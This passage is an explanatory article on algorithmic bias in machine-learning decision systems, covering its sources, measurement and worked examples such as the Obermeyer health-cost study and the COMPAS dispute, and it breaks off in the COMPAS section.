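# Bias in Machine-Learning Decision Systems: Its Sources, Detection and Removal, and the Reliability of Bias Checks

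## What bias means in a decision system

A machine-learning decision system scores or sorts people using patterns in past cases, and someone then acts on the result. For example, an employer invites an applicant to interview, a bank refuses a loan, or a welfare office opens an investigation. In the everyday sense, such a system is biased when it regularly treats some people worse than others, or makes more mistakes about them, without good reason. Most research concerns protected groups, which are defined by traits that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or disability.

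Concern about algorithmic bias is older than machine learning. Abeba Birhane's entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins with Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computerised banking helps large institutions preserve existing hierarchies. By the late 1990s algorithmic bias was an academic subject. The wider public took notice in 2016, when journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. They found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson discusses this finding in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020).

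### The parts of a decision system

A decision about a person depends on a chain of earlier choices. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) trace these choices in *Algorithmic bias*, using the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed, perhaps to decide whom to admit.

The university first has to decide what problem the system should solve. "Admit the students who will succeed" is too vague for a computer, and people on the same campus will disagree about whether success means good grades, a high salary after graduation, or the respect of fellow students. Someone must pick an outcome that the university has on record, such as first-year grades, and define success, perhaps as an average of B or better. That outcome is the label, which the model will predict. The developers also choose the input features, the facts about each applicant that the model may use, such as school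 grades and test scores.

They then run a learning algorithm over the records of past students, for whom they know both the features and the labels. This produces a model, a procedure that takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, such as a 70% chance of success. People use "algorithm" loosely for both the learning procedure and the resulting model. Fazelpour and Danks note that arguments about bias are nearly always about the model.

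A decision system is the model together with the rule and the people that turn its score into an action affecting an applicant. The university sets a threshold, the score above which it makes an offer. If it lowers the threshold from 70% to 60%, more applicants get in although the model has not changed. The action the score is used for matters as much as the threshold. Fazelpour and Danks point out that the same code might hurt a minority group when it is used for admissions and help that group when it is used to direct extra support. A human reviewer may also read some or all of the files and can overrule the score.

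The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explains the gap between the qualities a university wants to judge and the data it has. It uses a scheme by the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, who separate three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities the university cares about, such as intelligence and diligence, which nobody can observe directly. The observed space holds what the university has on file, such as grades and essays. The decision space holds the outcomes, which are accept, reject and defer. A learning algorithm can connect only the file to the outcome. The university has to assume that the file accurately reflects the qualities, and more data of the same kind will not confirm this.

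### Statistical, inductive and unfair bias

In statistics, a bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts this systematic error with random error, which balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one whose readings vary evenly around the true weight is only imprecise. Whether a measurement is biased depends on what it is supposed to measure. In The Gradient's example, an SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone does on the SAT, but it can be biased when an admissions office uses it to measure how well that person will do at college.

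Inductive bias, by contrast, is the set of assumptions that lets a learning algorithm go beyond its training examples. Past cases alone are compatible with many different predictions about the next one, so the algorithm needs assumptions to favour one prediction over the rest. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares this to human vision. The image on the retina is flat and could come from countless different scenes, so the visual system assumes that light comes from above and uses shading to tell bumps from hollows. This assumption is usually right, and without some assumption of this kind people could not see depth. Similarly, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out in 1980 that learning algorithms could not generalise at all without inductive bias.

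Unfair bias is a systematic difference in treatment or error that wrongly disadvantages a person or group. It can exist without statistical bias. If racism at a university lowers minority students' grades, a model may predict those grades perfectly and therefore reject applicants who would have done well at a fairer university. Conversely, designers may sometimes introduce statistical bias on purpose to correct for a societal one, as Julia Stoyanovich remarks in *DS-GA 3001.009*, a course on responsible data science. Calling a model "unbiased" is therefore of little use unless readers know which kind of bias is meant.

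### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) gives the best-known classification of unfair bias, which sorts cases by where the bias originates.

Preexisting bias is present in society, or in the people who design a system, before the system is built. Johnson describes a case that came to light in 1988 at St George's Hospital Medical School, where a program for screening applicants unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. The program had been written after careful study of how the staff made their choices. Technical bias arises from the limits of the machinery or from trying to express a vague concept in exact terms. For example, a screen too small to show every option favours the options that appear on it. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the actual users differ from those the designers expected.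 A system that gives written instructions to people who cannot read is one example.

Catherine Stinson argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) that the division into preexisting, technical and emergent bias is too coarse. One example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes during car rides and reported them to the system that allocated road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, so repairs would go there. This bias was preexisting, because the inequality came before the app, but it could equally be called technical, because the app depended on certain phones, or emergent, because the designers misjudged who would use it. Stinson proposes separating the question of where in the system the bias sits from the question of who, if anyone, is to blame for it, since repairs could go to the wrong streets without the designers intending anything unfair.

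### Implicit bias in people and in software

Psychologists call bias without intent implicit bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but distrusts feedback from female colleagues and hires men over equally qualified women. Because asking Frank what he thinks would not reveal this bias, psychologists use indirect measures. In the best known, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can. Researchers then compare their speed and errors when the pairings fit a stereotype and when they go against it. In one review of more than 700,000 test-takers, over 70% of white participants linked black faces with negative words more easily than with positive ones.

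It is less clear what the test measures. Its results correlate only weakly with people's self-reports (around 0.2 to 0.25), and more recent findings are evidence against the early view that people are unaware of their implicit biases.

Software has no beliefs for a hidden attitude to contradict, so the phrase needs a different meaning there. Johnson explains one using k-nearest neighbours, a very simple learning method. Suppose a program has a chart of known skis and snowboards, plotted by length and width. To classify a new object, it places the object on the chart, finds the five nearest known objects and takes the majority label. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the new object "snowboard". Now suppose each point is a person, age is the only feature, and the label is "good with computers" or "bad with computers". If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad",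 a new older person will be placed near them and get the same label. The code only calculates distances and counts labels, without mentioning older people, but its output is the same as if someone had written the stereotype as a rule.

Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit" because it appears in the pattern of outputs but is not stated anywhere in the system. She argues that some human bias may work the same way. *Varieties of Bias* describes three evaluators who reject Mary, an applicant to study mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. The second professes equality but somehow finds Mary less suitable. The third is a program that compares her with past students who went on to successful careers, most of whom were men. Johnson considers all three biased because each goes from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", regardless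 of what happens in between.

The account explains why reading the code for prejudice is a poor way to find it, but it does not show that a test designed for people will work on software. The Gradient describes how researchers adapted one such test, the Implicit Association Test, to word embeddings, which are models that turn each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. They found that male names lay closer to career words and female names closer to family words. But the original test times a person's responses, while the adapted one measures distances between lists of numbers, and Birhane's entry warns that adapting such tests uncritically can mislead.

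### Whether "biased" is already a verdict

Philosophers disagree about whether calling something biased condemns it. Johnson, like Louise Antony, treats the word as neutral. For her, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open, so the assumption that light comes from above is as much a bias as the rejection of Mary. Johnson argues that if all bias were bad, the ideal would be reasoning without bias, and nobody who reasoned that way could learn from experience. She accepts that her view needs a separate theory to tell harmful biases from useful ones.

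Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so accusing someone of bias normally means accusing them of error. This fits ordinary speech and explains why people who hold different norms accuse one another of bias. But some systematic errors don't sound like bias. A critic in *Bias* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) imagines a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call, equally often against both teams. This referee is bad at the job but hardly seems biased. Kelly also allows a harmless sense of the word, for things like biased coins, though Selim Berker doubts in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that any such sense exists.

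The dispute matters in practice because institutions act on the word "bias". *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority fares worse on those measures because of discrimination in schooling, housing and work. Some would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it deepens an injustice. The paper argues that calling it biased in a policy or a campaign means demanding that the bank fix it, compensate people or restrict its use, and that such a demand is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject it. This implies that the least demanding of the reasonable moral views wins, which the paper concedes many will find implausible. Even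 readers who reject that implication can accept the narrower point that people may agree on all the figures in the bank case and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Discrimination law has terms for the bank's situation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a group, as when a lender marks down applicants for their ethnicity. Disparate impact means that a rule that does not mention a group disadvantages its members more than other people, with or without hostile intent.

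Even a rule as seemingly innocent as alphabetical order can put one group at a disadvantage. When school boards in the Toronto area moved some teaching online in 2020, they assigned children to virtual classrooms by surname, and there were not yet enough teachers for the classes at the end of the alphabet. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons to begin. Stinson, who describes the case, calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Stinson also once supervised an examination in a hall where nearly all of the roughly 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. That sorting did not disadvantage them, because every hall had the same desks and light, whereas the Toronto classes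 did not all have teachers.

The choice of label can work in the same way. Fazelpour and Danks observe that if minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a university that selects on predicted first-year grades may reject some whom it would have admitted on predicted second-year grades. The two legal ideas can also conflict. A university that set a lower threshold for one group to even out the effects would be treating applicants differently because of their group.

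### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

An invented example illustrates how to measure such differences. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, all assessed by the same decision system. The labels mark 500 applicants in A and 200 in B as qualified. The system selects 500 people from A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from B, of whom 160 are qualified.

| Number of applicants | Group A | Group B |
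|---|---:|---:|
| Selected and qualified | 400 | 160 |
| Selected but not qualified | 100 | 40 |
| Rejected though qualified | 100 | 40 |
| Rejected and not qualified | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe the result, and each divides one count by another. Most confusion about them comes from losing track of which people the denominator counts.

| Rate | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
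|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who are qualified | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the system selects | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants whom the system selects | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
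| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom the system selects | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The four-fifths rule, a US guideline, compares selection rates between groups. Precision is also called positive predictive value, and the true positive rate is also called recall or sensitivity, as in the Coleridge Initiative's *Chapter 11 Bias and Fairness*. Precision and the true positive rate are equal here only because the system happens to select exactly as many people from each group as are qualified. With a higher or lower threshold, they would usually differ.

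"Qualified" in both tables means qualified according to the labels, which may be wrong. "Positive" means only that the system picked the person out. A false positive benefits these applicants, but for a defendant whom COMPAS wrongly flagged, it meant a wrong prediction of future crime.

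## How bias enters through data, labels and programming

The figures for groups A and B assume that the labels are correct. Bias can enter a decision system through its labels but also in other places, and fixing it in one place often doesn't fix it in another. Stinson divides the work of building a system into problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use, and gives examples of bias at each stage. In *Bias in AI systems*, Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) add the feedback that occurs when a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next.

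### The choice of problem and the sample

Some projects are flawed before anyone collects data. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a model on identity photographs to predict "criminality" from the shape of a face. They counted people with convictions as criminals. But police choose whom to suspect and courts choose whom to convict, so a link between faces and convictions may reflect those choices rather than conduct, and more photographs would not have fixed this. Stinson calls the project negligent, because Francis Galton tried much the same thing in the nineteenth century and the objections to his work are easy to find.

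Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to end up in the data, and collecting more data can help correct it. For example, if a survey's sign-up sheet hangs too high on a notice board, mostly tall people will sign it. In the standard example from machine learning, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial facial-analysis products in 2018 and found far more errors in classifying the sex of Black women than of white men. Researchers generally attribute this to training sets with too few Black and female faces. Speech recognition has a similar gap. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study of five US metropolitan areas in which commercial systems got about twice as many words wrong for Black speakers as for white speakers. They also warn against assuming that the result holds for Black speakers elsewhere, since errors in another country may depend on accent, dialect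 or income instead.

A dataset can also include many people from a group but little information about each of them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less reliably for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files are thin, with little borrowing history. The design of the scoring model mattered much less. Adding more people with equally thin files would not reduce the lender's uncertainty about any of them.

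### Labels that record past prejudice

A model trained on past decisions learns to repeat them. The St George's admissions program reproduced the habits of the medical school's staff, and press reports in 2018 described recruiting software at Amazon that penalised women. Hiring models often predict either an employer's past choices or supervisors' ratings, and prejudice can affect both.

The two groups of applicants show how such a label can hide the damage. Suppose that 300 people in group B could do the job, but only 200 are labeled qualified because past managers underrated the other 100. The system selected 40 of the 800 people in B labeled unqualified, or 5%. If it selects the 100 underrated people at the same rate, it selects 5 of them and rejects 95. It has then selected 165 of the 300 capable people, a true positive rate of 55%. An audit that uses the same labels will still report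 80%, the same as for group A.

### Medical spending as a label for illness

Even an accurately recorded label can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that selects patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the software, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

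The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. The sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race, to give every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

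Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been equally ill on average. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

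The software predicted medical spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, though insured patients can still lack transport to a clinic, time off work or trust in doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately must underestimate how ill Black patients are.

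The researchers next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. All three used the same method, left out race, and differed only in their label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs that the group accounts for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
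|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences in performance were modest. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled between models. Someone comparing the models on accuracy alone would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered.

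Doctors did not correct for the bias the label introduced. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and got the same result. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not change the sample, the inputs or the training method. The reduction was measured on stored data, so it does not show how many patients got better care.

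Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and asked how to catch such labels earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary validity checks would have passed the cost label, because spending is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the same health-cost case. Its developers reported that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. They already knew which label was at fault, so the test was easier than one on a new dataset would be.

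Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that label bias is fixable "at least in some circumstances". The qualification is fair because the data for a better label are not always recorded. The Framingham Risk Score, an early heart calculator, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Later calculators could add heart failure because hospitals record it. However, labels based on diagnoses miss illness that no doctor has identified. Coots and colleagues point out that a diabetes model trained on answers to "has a doctor ever told you that you have diabetes?" will underestimate the risk for people who seldom see a doctor. The count of chronic conditions in the Obermeyer study also depends partly on diagnoses, so the laboratory results are especially useful support.

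### Proxies for group membership

The health software was biased even though race was not one of its inputs. Other inputs can act as proxies for a characteristic that has been left out. For example, a postcode may indicate race, and a gap in employment may indicate motherhood. Inputs can also be proxies for access to a service. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict stroke. These are not relevant to stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

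Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding a variable to a model can do harm when the label is faulty. Many developers include every variable they have because they assume a useless one will do no harm. The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrest, although the judge wants to know whether the person will commit a crime.

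Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and only a sixth in the second's. The arrests then suggest about six offences for the first person and eighteen for the second. If past behaviour predicts future behaviour, the first person is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested. In that case, a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will predict arrests better but give the higher score to the first person, who is less likely to offend.

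Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state this as a mathematical condition. Let Y be the true outcome (offending), Y′ the label (arrest), Z the doubtful input (heavy policing) and X the other inputs (past arrests). Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z correlates positively with Y′ but negatively with Y, or the other way round. A model trained on Y′ then predicts Y with a smaller average squared error if it leaves Z out. The result also holds if Z has no correlation with Y. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with Z.

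Developers can compute the correlation between Z and Y′ from their data, but usually not the correlation between Z and Y, because nobody has a full record of undetected crime. When the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions. Deciding whether to drop an input therefore requires a judgement about how the label was produced, and someone who knows local policing may be better placed to make it than someone who knows only the dataset.

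### Whether only data can be biased

In June 2020 a tool that sharpens blurred photographs turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from pictures taken in Senegal. This led to a heated argument between him and Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time.

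Stinson defends the opposing view that algorithms can be biased too. She attributes part of the disagreement to different meanings of "algorithm". It sounds silly to call an algorithm biased if the word means a piece of pure mathematics, or to deny that it can be biased if the word means a whole automated system used by a police force. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for carrying out a particular task.

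Her clearest example uses artificial data with one large, spread-out group and one small group some way off. A method called k-means sorts the points into a chosen number of clusters, in this case two, by placing the cluster centres so that the total distance from the points to their centres is as small as possible. It puts both centres inside the large group, because that gives the smallest total, and the small group ends up far from either. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the quantity that the method minimises and kept the data the same, each group got its own centre.

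Maximising average accuracy can also bias a model against a minority. Suppose 900 applicants come from a majority and 100 from a minority. A model that misclassifies 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority makes 45 + 40 = 85 mistakes. A model that misclassifies 10% of each group makes 100. Training for average accuracy favours the first model.

In 2020, the pandemic cancelled the UK's A-level examinations, the final school examinations that decide university places, and an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to match earlier years' results. It relied heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, none of its pupils could get one, however good their work. Some pupils fell from an A* in their mock examinations to a C and lost places at elite universities. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods,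 and days of protest followed. Stinson blames the model rather than the data, because the records covered every school and examination results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. A defender of LeCun could answer that a school's past results were the wrong evidence about an individual pupil. But the records were accurate as records of schools, and the model used them to limit the grades that individual pupils could get.

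The bias against Chinese-Canadian families in the Toronto school boards' alphabetical class lists is even harder to blame on data, because the children's surnames were correct. To remove it, the boards needed a different rule or more teachers.

LeCun was probably right about what would have most improved the photograph tool, but his Senegal example supports Stinson's argument. If a system makes everyone look white when trained on one set of pictures and African when trained on another, its method shifts faces towards whichever group is the majority. Better data would change who this tendency harms, or how many people, while a different objective might weaken the tendency itself.

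### Feedback from the system's own decisions

Once a system is in use, its decisions limit what anyone can learn about it. An employer that hires 500 people from group A and 200 from group B will find out how those 700 perform, but not how the 140 qualified people it turned away would have performed. If it retrains the model on the people it hired, the new data will contain no evidence that those rejections were mistakes.

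Predictive policing can create a feedback loop. If a model sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime, officers will record more crime there, and a model retrained on those records will be more likely to send patrols back. This can happen even if people offend at the same rate in every district.

Stinson's best-documented examples come from recommendation software. Many services recommend items that similar users liked, so a new film with no ratings can't be recommended this way, while a popular one collects more ratings because more people see it. Works by and for minorities can lose out even among viewers who would have preferred them, and low sales then make the next such work harder to fund. Search engines have a similar effect, since people tend to click on the top results. One study found that a growing share of academic citations has gone to the most-cited 5% of papers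 since Google Scholar appeared. Academic publishing changed in other ways over the same years, so this finding is only suggestive.

Feedback can also undo a correction for bias. Ahmad and colleagues note that an adjusted threshold may satisfy a fairness measure at first but gradually stop satisfying it as people respond to the system.

### The prejudices of programmers

Biased software is often attributed to biased programmers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly four-fifths were taking a demanding course at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people outside the training data. The scores came from an OECD survey of adult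 skills in several countries, so the researchers could check the predictions against the true scores. They collected 8.2 million predictions in total.

They assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- One group received training data with a realistic selection bias, in which some kinds of people were missing.
- Another received data without that bias.
- A third received the biased data with a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
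- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

The researchers also varied the rewards for good performance within each group. To check for discrimination directly, they included pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for sex. The engineers took an Implicit Association Test on gender and careers.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came, unexpectedly, from engineers working longer and responding more to the rewards when they had good data. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased programs.

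The make-up of a team could still matter. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging them helped little, whereas averaging a man's program with a woman's cancelled some of the errors. This supports mixed teams even if women are no less prejudiced than men.

Training the engineers had mixed results. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

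This is good evidence that programmers' prejudices do not pass directly into their code, at least for a task like this one. It does not rule out bias from the people who commission and design decision systems, because the researchers had already chosen the problem, the label and the population. Obermeyer's case shows how much the choice of label alone can matter. The biased data also left people out, which is a different fault from prejudiced labels. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to say much about them separately, and the Implicit Association Test is a weak predictor of behavior. Cowgill and colleagues say that many of the results may be specific to their setting.

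### Bias in language models

Instead of training a model on its own records, an employer can now ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to rank applicants. This leaves no single label to inspect for bias. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The employer then writes a prompt that describes the job and what to look for.

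Bias can enter a language model's decisions through pretraining, post-training or the prompt. Pretraining text contains stereotypes about who does which work. Post-training can suppress these stereotypes, leave them in place or overcorrect for them. A prompt that asks for someone who will "fit in with the team" doesn't define the problem clearly, so the model has to infer what fitting in means.

Measuring stereotypes in a generative model requires choosing a reference, whereas for an ordinary model one can compare predictions with labels. Ahmad and colleagues describe a stereotype as a gap between the average of the model's outputs and a reference average that someone has to supply from outside. If a model writes stories about nurses, the reference might be the actual share of nurses who are women, or half, and the same stories could pass by one standard and fail by the other. The review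 also classes these stereotypes as feedback, on the ground that they arise after repeated interaction with users. That seems too narrow, because a model can produce a stereotype in its first answer to a new user, in which case the source must be the training or the prompt.

Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models made racist associations when they read African American dialect, even if the text never mentioned race. Post-training on human feedback hid the models' overt prejudice but left the covert associations from pretraining in place. A model can therefore answer questions about race without showing prejudice and still rate an applicant lower because of the dialect in a cover letter. Post-training may also partly explain why hiring bias has reversed direction between model generations, but developers also change the pretraining text between generations, so the reversal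 alone cannot show whether post-training contributed.

Separating the sources properly would take an experiment that, like Cowgill's, changes one factor at a time. A researcher could give identical prompts to the same model before and after post-training, then keep the model fixed and vary the wording of the prompts. Someone with access only to the finished model can run only the second test, so they may learn that the model is biased without learning which stage of training to change.

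## Why no decision system can be free of every bias

A bias may be impossible to remove even after its source is found. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that no decision system can be free of bias at all. They offer three separate arguments, based on the nature of learning, the choices that designers have to make, and the arithmetic of error rates. The arguments use different senses of "bias", and none of them proves that every system treats people unfairly.

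### Learning needs assumptions

Suppose an employer has records of only two kinds of past employee. People with both a degree and work experience did well, and people with neither did badly. Of two new applicants, one has only a degree and the other has only experience. Four rules based on whether someone has a degree and whether they have experience fit the records perfectly, but they disagree about the new applicants.

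| Applicant | On record | Rule: degree needed | Rule: experience needed | Rule: either is enough | Rule: both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and experience | Did well | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Neither | Did badly | Badly | Badly | Badly | Badly |
| Degree only | Unknown | Well | Badly | Well | Badly |
| Experience only | Unknown | Badly | Well | Well | Badly |

For each new applicant, two of the four rules predict success and two predict failure. All four already match the records, so studying the records more closely will not break the tie. The employer needs some further reason, an inductive bias, to prefer one rule. Mitchell used the same reasoning to argue that algorithms cannot generalise without an inductive bias. If an algorithm treats every rule that fits its data as equally good, the rules will split evenly over any new case, so the algorithm can only look up the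 cases it has already seen.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, extends this to the average performance of learning algorithms. Suppose a different one of the four rules is true in each of four worlds. An algorithm that always picks the degree rule gets both new applicants right in one world, both wrong in another, and one of the two right in each of the others. On average it is right half the time, as is every other way of predicting, including tossing a coin. Wolpert showed that learning algorithms in general perform equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible pattern in the data.

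That average gives full weight to patterns nobody expects to see, such as ones in which nearly identical people have unrelated outcomes. In real data, similar people tend to have similar outcomes, so some algorithms do work better than others. The theorem proves only that these algorithms work better because their assumptions suit the data they are used on.

A learning algorithm has to make some assumption, but that does not mean it has to make a prejudiced one. Suppose the employer's records also include each person's sex. The assumption that sex makes no difference to performance is itself an inductive bias, since no finite set of records can prove it, and most people would want a hiring model to make that assumption.

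The choice of assumption can still affect groups differently. If women in this trade are more likely than men to have experience without a degree, the degree rule will turn away more women than the experience rule would. The records give no reason to prefer either rule, so the employer is free to take that difference into account.

### Choices about which errors matter

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that evidence alone cannot settle which hypotheses to accept. Scientists never have complete proof of a hypothesis, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so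 accepting the first hypothesis requires much stronger evidence. Scientists therefore have to make ethical judgements even when their data are flawless. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

In a decision system, the same judgement appears as a number. Suppose that rejecting a qualified applicant is r times as bad as selecting an unqualified one. To minimise expected harm, the employer should select everyone whose chance of being qualified is above 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad and 25% if a wrong rejection is three times as bad. For criminal courts, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone who will not offend. Ratios of 2.6 and 15 give thresholds of about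 28% and 6%. More data about defendants cannot settle which figure is right, because the answer depends partly on how much one person's liberty counts against another's safety.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave this choice to whoever has to act. Similarly, a developer could supply a calibrated score and let the court set the threshold. Rudner had anticipated the point and answered that reporting a probability of 70% already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She relaxes his assumption about the form in which scientists report their results and also relies on the difference between private and public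 decisions.

Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* extends the argument to machine learning, with software that predicts reoffending as its main case. People who want to keep algorithms neutral usually place the values in the input data or in the resulting decisions. Johnson argues that this leaves out design choices. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of "Algorithmic bias"*, these include the goal, the criteria for success, what counts as a mistake and which data are important.

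The reply works well for the threshold, which a user can move, but less well for choices made before training. For example, a developer who trains for average accuracy may in effect choose to serve a majority better than a minority. An employer who receives only the scores cannot recover the lost accuracy for the minority by moving the threshold.

Johnson's argument therefore supports the conclusion that someone's values shape every decision system. It does not follow that those values are bad or hostile to any group. Treating mistakes about group A and group B as equally serious is also a value choice.

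### The COMPAS dispute

The argument from arithmetic became famous through COMPAS, software made by Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about previous arrests, work, housing, drug use and similar matters. The questionnaire has no question about race. ProPublica's journalists collected the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated a score above 4 as high. Besides the nearly twofold gap in wrongly flagged defendants, they found that among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have received a low score.

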